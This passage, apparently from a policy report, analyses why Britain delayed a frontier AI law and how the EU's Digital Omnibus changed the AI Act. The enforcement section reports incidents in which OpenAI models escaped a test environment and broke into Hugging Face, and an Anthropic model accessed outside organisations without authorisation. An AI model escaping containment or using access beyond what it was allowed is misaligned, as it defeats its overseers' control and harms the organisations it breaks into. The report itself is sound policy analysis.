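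The June episode supports two opposite conclusions. A minister who saw how much depended on foreign models might become more anxious not to upset their suppliers. Another might conclude that restraint achieves little, since Washington had cut off a country that had been as accommodating as it could reasonably be.

Changes in American policy also weakened the case for delay. In the June debate Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, said that regulation across all industries would come and that the only question was when. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, she cited Trump's new executive order and described it as "compelling" developers to submit new models for review, although the order was voluntary. Still, a supporter of regulation could now cite US policy as an example to follow, when eighteen months earlier it had been the reason to wait.

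### What Burnham's government sought

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and inherited the promise. His ministers kept saying they might legislate but did not introduce the bill. In early September the government declined to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was still exploring narrower measures on national security.

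A week later a spokesperson said "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the Labour MP Liam Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which was pressing for legislation.

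A different parliamentary committee had already called for a dedicated law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so a bill that satisfied it would look very different from one on testing frontier models. This difference helps explain why no bill emerged despite agreement that Britain needed "an AI bill".

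On 12 October, the government then promised to explore using its existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against emerging AI risks, including autonomous systems escaping human oversight. The bill protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which set out the plan, ministers also said they would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary."

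Later that month the government proposed a new clause for the bill. In a critical UnHerd article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) explained how the clause could apply to AI developers. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, ministers could treat the developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. They could inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it if it refused. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers, because the government had introduced them at the last main stage for amendments.

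The clause is hard to reconcile with a policy of deregulating to please AI companies, because the government chose to make this demand of foreign developers. It is narrower than the manifesto promise in one way, since it starts from an essential service's use of a model.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British policy, including no legal power to obtain models or stop a release, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no compulsory reporting of incidents. The committee recommended combining targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it judged that none would be enough alone.

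The committee also disputed the assumption that rules reduce growth. It cited an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but argued that people and businesses would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. If the committee is right, a testing law has an economic benefit as well as a safety benefit, and a minister who considers only companies' objections overlooks it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on regulation increasing trust, and nobody has measured that effect for frontier models.

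On 30 November, Burnham set out four principles for AI to MPs: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and the use of AI for good (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He wanted to build international agreement on them during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Byrne asked whether the laboratories would accept this, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

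### Reynolds and the fear of losing models

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law in a BBC interview. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release, as happens with aircraft and medicines. Reynolds said removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), his main worry was that Britain might take a legal step and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models".

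Reynolds starts from the fact that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, which British firms and public bodies buy by subscription or through cloud services. If Britain made independent testing a condition of release, a developer might launch late there, withhold its best version or not launch at all. British companies would then compete without tools that foreign rivals had, and British security staff would have to defend networks without the models that attackers might be using.

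Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports a related fear among officials that a new regulator could reduce the AI Security Institute's early access to American models. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and regulation might make them less willing to do so. Britain would then know less about the models just as they became more dangerous.

Both fears differ from investment competition in several ways.

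| | Investment competition | Fear of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| What Britain could lose | Laboratories, data centres, capital | New models, and early access for the institute |
| Who gains from Britain's loss | The country that receives the investment | No other country, except through weaker British competitors |
| What the company gives up | The cost of moving | Its British sales |
| Effect of other countries' cuts | Britain becomes less attractive | Little direct effect on British access |
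| Effect of a common rule | Stops countries undercutting each other | Makes it costlier for a company to refuse |

In the worked example, government A lost *m* units of investment when B cut its rules. Britain, by contrast, could lose access to a model even if no other government changed anything, and would not lose it merely because France deregulated. The decision depends on how much Britain values access, how likely a law is to end it, and how much harm the law would prevent. A minister who values access at ten times the harm prevented will postpone the law if the chance of losing access is above one in ten.

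Reynolds came closer to the standard argument in one remark, that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. But his central claim was about access. Fear of losing access to a product can still hold standards down, because each smaller country may leave regulation to someone else. This is a collective action problem, but it is not a race to the bottom unless countries successively cut their standards.

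A developer would have little financial reason to withdraw from Britain over a test that delayed a launch by a month, because it would lose about a month of British sales by complying and all of them by staying away. It would have more reason to withdraw if complying could expose trade secrets, or if it feared that other countries would copy the British rule. A threat to withhold early access from the institute is much easier to carry out, because the institute is not a paying customer.

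There is some evidence that products arrive late. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The figure for the EU, which has its AI Act, was 11%. The higher EU figure fits Reynolds's worry, though Britain and the EU differ in other ways too. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or ordinary commercial choices must account for its 7%.

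No account of Reynolds's interview names a developer that had threatened to withhold a model from Britain over compulsory testing. The companies' public statements instead suggested support for regulation. Business Quarter reported in September that OpenAI had backed binding British requirements for the few developers of the most capable models. Burnham had also heard calls for intervention from inside the industry. A company may support regulation in principle but resist a particular bill, as OpenAI did in California. Even so, Reynolds was describing a possible reaction rather than responding to a threat.

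Washington, too, can cut off Britain's access, as events in June 2026 showed. If ministers feared that the US government would retaliate against a British law by restricting exports, the mechanism would be closer to coercion than to competition. The American testing centre's mission to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation gives that fear some basis. But no report of the interview mentions an American threat, and Reynolds did not say who would end the access.

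Byrne answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain already does this with imported cars, and a developer could not escape the rule by moving its headquarters. Such a rule works less well for models with downloadable weights, since users in Britain can download them from foreign websites without buying anything. Byrne's committee warned that such models are hard to control once released.

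Reynolds preferred an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the G20 presidency, with Burnham keeping the option of acting sooner at home. This follows sensibly from Reynolds's argument, because a company that refused a test required by many large economies would lose sales in all of them, while one that complied might have to take the test only once. But the agreement would need US support, and Trump still opposed legislation, so Britain could wait years for it.

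Reynolds's own government had just sought power to make foreign developers test their models, and this is the biggest weakness in his case. Ministers could defend the clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as less likely to drive products away, because it applied only through essential services. But a developer whose model is used by hospitals and power companies might not see much difference.

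### Domestic causes of the delay

Copyright was the most serious domestic obstacle. The government had proposed making it easier for developers to train models on protected works unless the owners objected, and the creative industries opposed this. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that opponents tried to force new protections into law in 2025. They failed, but ministers accepted a timetable that required a substantive update by 18 March 2026. Once Kyle had decided to combine copyright with the frontier AI bill, the copyright dispute could also delay legislation on catastrophic risk.

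Copyright is also an unusually good test of the race explanation, because a developer can escape the rule by moving. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London-based developer of image models, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A government determined to attract laboratories would have had strong reason to relax the copyright restriction on training first, but it was still in place in October 2026.

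Narayan even used copyright as a reason not to pass a frontier AI law. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres and power to build it and because copyright made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training is lawful with a licence or with the developer's own material, and copyright owners usually enforce their rights through civil claims. Narayan also overlooked the purpose of the promised law, which was to deal with models that people in Britain use, wherever companies train them.

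Changes of minister also delayed the bill. Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025 and Kendall took over. Less than a year later Burnham abolished her department. Narayan then handled AI from the Cabinet Office, while Reynolds spoke on it as business secretary. The bill needed a new sponsor each time. A short bill with a committed sponsor might have survived these changes, but this one was large and was also meant to settle copyright.

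Lack of parliamentary time is a less convincing excuse. The government found time for other technology legislation, including the cyber bill and a measure the minister described in the June Lords debate, which would let businesses test new products under supervision before wider release. A testing duty on a few companies could have been a short bill, as ministers had first planned. Kendall's choice of child safety over a broad AI bill reflected domestic priorities, since parents vote and few voters had heard of pre-release model testing.

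These causes do not all cover the same period. If the Guardian's sources were right, concern about Trump and about Britain's appeal to AI companies best explains the delay in early 2025. From that summer, the larger bill and the copyright dispute could have delayed the law by themselves. Fear of losing access became prominent only after June 2026, so it cannot explain why ministers missed their deadline eighteen months earlier.

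## What the EU Digital Omnibus changed

Unlike Britain, the EU already had an AI law to cut. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its four main sets of duties had different start dates, according to the law firm Cooley. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Transparency duties, which include labelling deepfakes and telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The most demanding duties fall on suppliers of high-risk systems, who must control the quality of their data, document how the system works and make sure that people can oversee it. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit, education and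 law enforcement, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

### Two proposals with one name

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two proposals, both called the Digital Omnibus. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. One proposal amended the AI Act. The other would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, along with rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents.

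*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the claimed saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that the AI proposal alone would save €297 million to €433 million. Coverage often treats the AI proposal and the wider package as one, which makes the change to AI rules look larger than it was.

The data proposal was still a draft in late 2026. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI. They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament. In its *Data Privacy Ranking*, the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts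 more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR tabled by members of the Parliament.

The AI proposal moved much faster because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun in August 2026. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over which product laws the Act should cover (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament held its final vote on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The Council approved the text on 29 June, and it took effect as Regulation 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

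### Three versions of the rules

The final law differs from the Commission's proposal on most of the disputed points. The last column follows the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Regulation 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards and guidance are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
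| High-risk duties, AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards and guidance are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in sensitive areas that suppliers judge not to be high-risk | Supplier registers them | No registration | Supplier registers them with fewer details |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments and Commission encourage companies | Companies take supporting measures; no set level |
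| Small mid-caps (firms just above the EU's limit for small and medium-sized) | Same rules as large firms | Simpler paperwork, lower maximum fines | Same, but no lower maximum for banned uses |
| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law both apply | No change | Machinery law takes over most duties |
| Sensitive personal data for finding bias | Suppliers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All suppliers and users, if necessary | All suppliers and users, if strictly necessary |
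| AI Office's role over AI systems | Could supervise systems that a developer builds on its own model | Sole supervisor of most such systems and of AI in very large platforms | Same, extended to corporate groups, with detailed powers |
| Marking AI output, systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes intimate images without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

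### The delay and its permanent effects

The biggest change is the delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission justified it mainly by the late arrival of technical standards, and its proposal tied the start of the duties to those standards. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the necessary support was ready, the rules would have applied to high-risk systems used by employers and banks from 1 June 2027. Parliament and the Council removed this trigger and fixed the start at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This gives companies certainty but rules out an earlier start that would have benefited the public.

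The delay will permanently exempt some systems from the Act's high-risk duties. These do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the supplier later makes significant changes to the design. For example, a company might launch a tool for screening job applications in November 2026. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk rules from its first day. Now the company can sell it without meeting those rules, even after they take effect on 2 December 2027, unless it significantly changes the design.

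The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a supplier sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical ones. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, the exemption's effect depends on how often suppliers redesign their products. Software suppliers update often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but the rule also gives them a reason to avoid major changes.

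But enforcement would probably have been patchy under the original date. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and each country had to notify the Commission of a single contact point by 2 August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament research service briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). So in many countries, a person rejected by an unlawful hiring system in August 2026 might have had no working regulator to complain to.

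### What Parliament and the Council restored

A supplier whose AI system is used in a sensitive area can exempt it from the high-risk rules if the supplier decides that the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The original Act required the supplier to register such a system in an EU database, so that others could see who had claimed the exemption. The Commission wanted to end this requirement and rely on the supplier's internal record, which regulators could ask to see. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but removed two of the details that suppliers had to provide.

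The Digital Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty, but less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted governments merely to encourage companies to train their staff. The final law still requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty had applied since February 2025, so weakening it is an exception to the claim in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act, that "nothing already in force was rolled back". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that organisations using high-risk systems still face more specific training requirements.

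The change on bias is harder to classify as deregulation. To find out whether a system discriminates, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, health or religion, which the GDPR normally protects closely. The Commission wanted to let suppliers and users of any AI system process such data for this purpose where necessary. The final law also allows this, but restores the original Act's stricter test, along with conditions such as deleting the data once the company has corrected the bias. The change weakens privacy protection to strengthen protection against discrimination, and companies still do not have to look for bias.

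The Omnibus kept most of the relief the Commission had proposed for growing firms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines a small mid-cap as a company with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Most breaches of the Act carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps the lower figure now applies, so the maximum for a firm with turnover of €150 million falls from €15 million to €4.5 million. The Commission had wanted to extend this to fines for banned uses, but Parliament and the Council excluded them. They also prevented small firms with close ownership ties to other companies from using a simplified quality control system.

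### What they cut beyond the proposal

Parliament and the Council defended parts of the original Act but also cut it back. They added the cut for machinery and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the term that decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient now falls outside the definition, unless its failure would endanger someone. A feature that suggests settings on a machine would probably be exempt, unlike one that stops the machine when a hand gets too close.

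The Omnibus moves the duties for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. If it meets the deadline, manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two and the public will lose little protection. If it is late, AI in machinery will temporarily go without these requirements, even though the AI Act's duties will already apply to other products.

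The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to identify other product laws that already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It can then exempt the products those laws cover from the overlapping parts of the Act, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

### Where the law became stricter

The new ban covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Lewis Silkin credits the European Parliament with the idea. The ban applies to apps built for the purpose, and to general image generators if users can foreseeably produce such material with them and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. Systems already on sale are not exempt.

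Parliament and the Council also cut the Commission's proposed grace period for marking AI output from six months to four. Companies must mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Those with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had to comply from 2 August.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the most. It now has sole authority over most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep authority over some areas, including policing, border control, the courts and critical infrastructure. Parliament and the Council wrote the office's powers over these systems into the law, although the Commission had planned to define them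 in a later measure. The office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, demand access to a system, impose fines and charge companies for investigating breaches. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

Suppliers whose AI systems end up in high-risk uses also face stricter rules. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must provide technical documents, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such use. A supplier that refuses now risks a fine. This helps smaller European firms that build on other companies' AI, and adds work for the suppliers.

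### Which companies got the relief

The Omnibus gave companies relief mostly by postponing the high-risk duties, and its exemption for systems already on sale will make part of that relief permanent. It repealed little outright, removing an AI literacy target and some paperwork and taking some product components out of the high-risk category. For people judged by hiring or credit software, this is real deregulation, at least until December 2027. Developers of frontier models got much less relief.

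This matters for the content test, which is whether a government cut rules that bear on businesses that can relocate. The high-risk duties bind any company that sells or uses AI in Europe, wherever it is based, much as Colorado's 2024 act would have bound lenders in other states. Postponing them therefore gives a supplier little reason to stay in Europe or move there. Many of the organisations that use these systems, such as schools, hospitals and local employers, could not leave anyway.

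The Omnibus left in place all the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which a government trying to attract frontier laboratories would be expected to loosen first. These developers must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice on these duties general validity across the EU, but the code was voluntary.

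Centralised supervision may suit large developers in one respect, since they will deal with one office in Brussels for most of their own products instead of authorities in 27 countries. But the Commission also gave that office more authority over them, which a government competing on leniency would have had little reason to do.

The content test does not rule out regulatory competition altogether. Investors may have read the delay as a sign that Europe would regulate less in future. A European start-up that sells mainly at home also bears more of the Act's cost, relative to its size, than an American company for which Europe is one of several markets. Reducing that cost could help the start-up survive, although it would also help its foreign competitors in Europe.

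The unfinished data proposal would fit investment competition better. The GDPR covers everything a company established in the EU does with personal data, but it covers a company elsewhere mainly when that company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. A laboratory can therefore reduce its exposure to the GDPR by training models outside Europe, and easier rules on training would remove part of the reason to do so. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, collects criticism of the plan, including a warning in November 2026 that it could weaken workers' rights over their data. The plan had not been adopted, so it cannot count as a cut to EU rules.

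### Enforcement against model developers since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For the additional tasks in the Omnibus alone, the Commission had estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could move from other work.

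The first case had already come in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September, but that was probably when the Commission publicly confirmed them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The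 second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission also took a harder public tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced". That was closer to the truth for general-purpose models but wrong for high-risk systems, for which the EU had just postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in products.

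In October the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

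Legal experts quoted in the Euronews report disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's exemption for some research and development is likely one difficulty, because the OpenAI models were being tested when they escaped. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over models before release, which is one of the most dangerous stages.

Requests for information are easy for the Commission to make, and companies can answer them without changing a product. Accounts of its enforcement up to early December include no fines, orders to change a model, or recalls. An order that kept an American model off the European market would be a much harder test of whether the Commission puts its rules ahead of access to the technology.

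## Who pushed for the EU Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the AI Act, but that November it proposed delaying much of the law. Between those two decisions, American officials were threatening tariffs over EU digital rules. European Newsroom reported that Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the AI Act, accused Washington of driving attempts to dismantle the EU's digital laws and warned Europeans not to be "useful idiots". But European governments and companies had complained about those laws long before Trump returned to office.

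### From the Draghi report to the November proposal

In September 2024, two months before the US election, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had commissioned. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, in a passage quoted by Legal Dive. He praised the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He proposed simplifying the GDPR, enforcing it uniformly and removing its overlaps with the AI Act, as quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, but did not yet call for a pause.

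Biden was still president at the time and his executive order on AI was in force, so there was no American deregulation for Draghi to respond to. He was worried about America's lead in technology.

The Commission turned his diagnosis into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass, in January 2025. Kamath and Teevan's *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’* notes that, besides simplifying rules, the Compass promised EU-wide incorporation for start-ups and another attempt to integrate Europe's capital markets. Von der Leyen also told her commissioners to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, according to *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

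On 11 February, the day Vance spoke at the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 draft law that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals after criticism at the summit. The official reason was that there was "no foreseeable agreement" on the text (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Virkkunen denied any American influence but gave a different reason, that the Commission wanted less bureaucracy and more competitiveness (Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*).

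The Commission was still trying to save the directive in July 2024, when it sent Parliament and the Council an updated version (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). But according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. The timing of the withdrawal fits American influence better than that of any other EU action in 2025. But the withdrawal is also easy to explain without that influence, because the Commission lost little by dropping a draft that governments could not agree on.

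Calls to delay the AI Act itself came in the summer. At a meeting of ministers on 5 June, Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic asked for one of at least two years. In early July, the heads of about fifty European companies and business associations asked for a two-year "clock-stop" in an open letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered on 4 July that "there is no grace period, there is no pause".

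His refusal was less absolute than it sounded. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* explains that he meant the legal deadlines then in force, and another spokesperson said that all options remained open for the planned omnibus. Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

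Draghi called for a pause on 16 September, at a conference marking a year since his report. The Commission opened a month-long call for evidence on the omnibus the same day. A week later Euronews (2025) still reported that the package would not completely overhaul the Act. On 23 October the heads of the EU's national governments asked for more simplification of digital rules, and on 19 November the Commission published its proposals.

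The drive to simplify EU digital law began while Biden was in office, so it cannot have been a response to Trump's repeal. Governments and companies began pressing for a delay to the AI Act later, in June 2025, and the Commission took up the idea that autumn, after months of tariff threats. American pressure could therefore have influenced the delay, but it did not start the simplification programme that the delay was part of.

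### Fear of falling behind America and China

Draghi's figures showed the EU trailing the United States and China in AI. American companies had received 61% of worldwide funding for leading AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6% (ANSA, 2024). *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) also cites figures from the report. Since 2017, 73% of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, had come from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States.

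Draghi also reported that firms were leaving, a common fear about regulatory competition. Of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion) founded in the EU, 40 had moved abroad, mostly to the United States. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, uses the figure to argue that regulation is driving innovators away. The AI Act can't have caused much of this, because none of its duties applied when Draghi published the number. A start-up that moves to California must also still comply with the Act when it sells in Europe. The firms that moved may well have done so for American capital or customers.

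Draghi thought only larger companies, which are often not European, could afford to comply with so many laws. Cutting rules for that reason is a form of industrial policy, and it would make sense even if rules abroad were no laxer and no company was thinking of leaving.

The Commission promised to strengthen competitiveness by reducing burdens while keeping its standards high. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the AI proposal, on the grounds that the changes were technical. The savings it published cover administrative costs and do not include investment that Europe might attract or keep. More than half of them came from loosening the AI literacy duty, which applied to organisations of every kind, including many that could never relocate. So although the Commission was worried about Europe's weakness in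 AI, there is little sign that it aimed to attract or keep particular firms.

Critics reply that regulation is not what holds Europe back. Csernatoni blames a fragmented market, a shortage of investors willing to take risks and dependence on American cloud companies, which hold nearly 70% of the European market. Kamath and Teevan give a similar list, as does ECFR. Their case is good, and Draghi described several of the same weaknesses. But it concerns whether the policy will work, and the Commission could have cut rules to catch up with America even if the cuts will not achieve that. Cutting a rule is also easier than persuading 27 governments to merge their capital markets.

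### The missing standards

The documentary evidence for practical need is stronger than the evidence for competitiveness. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, a maker of hiring software must decide for itself how good its data has to be or how much human oversight is enough, and defend that choice to a regulator.

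In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. But *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a September 2025 presentation, forecast the first standards for the second half of 2026, so companies might have had to obey the law for months before receiving them. The presentation attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the need for consensus among representatives from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

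CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two bodies resorted to in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. The target was still the last quarter of 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards were delayed further, to April 2027.

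This is strong evidence of learning, because the problem was on record before the November proposal and the people reporting it had little to gain from a weaker law. National authorities were late too. Large companies take part in the standards committees, so a sceptic might suspect them of slowing the work to postpone the law. Csernatoni cites an analysis by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that a few technology giants had great influence over how the guidelines treat fundamental rights. That influence could have weakened the standards, but the analysis does not show that anyone delayed them on purpose.

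However, the Commission could have dealt with the missing standards without a delay, by publishing guidance sooner and telling regulators to be patient at first. In its own consultation, small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. The Commission chose to change the law, and once it was amending the AI Act, it also proposed cuts to requirements that did not depend on technical standards, such as training staff and entering systems in a database.

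### Governments that never liked the rules

Some European governments had opposed strict digital rules for a decade. *Deregulatory avant-garde* (Šitera and Eberle, 2026) traces this opposition to a group now called the D9+, made up mostly of Nordic, Benelux, Baltic and Central European countries. The group came together in the mid-2010s as dissenters in the GDPR negotiations. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, its members asked for voluntary rules on AI and warned against "unnecessary burdens or barriers" for European business.

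For years these countries could only soften EU laws. The Czech government, for example, worked quietly through officials to win exemptions for smaller firms. Šitera and Eberle argue that with the Omnibus they began actively pushing for deregulation. Sweden, Finland and Czechia supported it most eagerly, and Denmark, which chaired the Council in late 2025, guided the governments' discussions. The commissioners who presented the package came from Finland, Ireland and Latvia. Their nationalities are weak evidence of their countries' influence, because commissioners are supposed to act independently of their home governments, but the countries' record since 2020 is stronger evidence.

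Three larger countries, France, Germany and Italy, also raised objections in late 2023 that nearly blocked the AI Act after negotiators had finished it. Germany moved further towards deregulation when its government changed in 2025. Shortly before the Omnibus was proposed, French and German leaders nevertheless assured a summit in Berlin that it would not weaken digital rights. They evidently expected voters to dislike an outright cut to those rights.

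Press coverage also pointed to a new alliance of centre-right and far-right parties in the European Parliament. Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so the alliance could have influenced the November proposal only by making it more likely to pass. The alliance did not produce a uniformly weaker text. In September 2025 Parliament had insisted that simplification must not weaken digital rights, and in 2026 it agreed with the Council to keep the registration requirement that the Commission wanted to drop.

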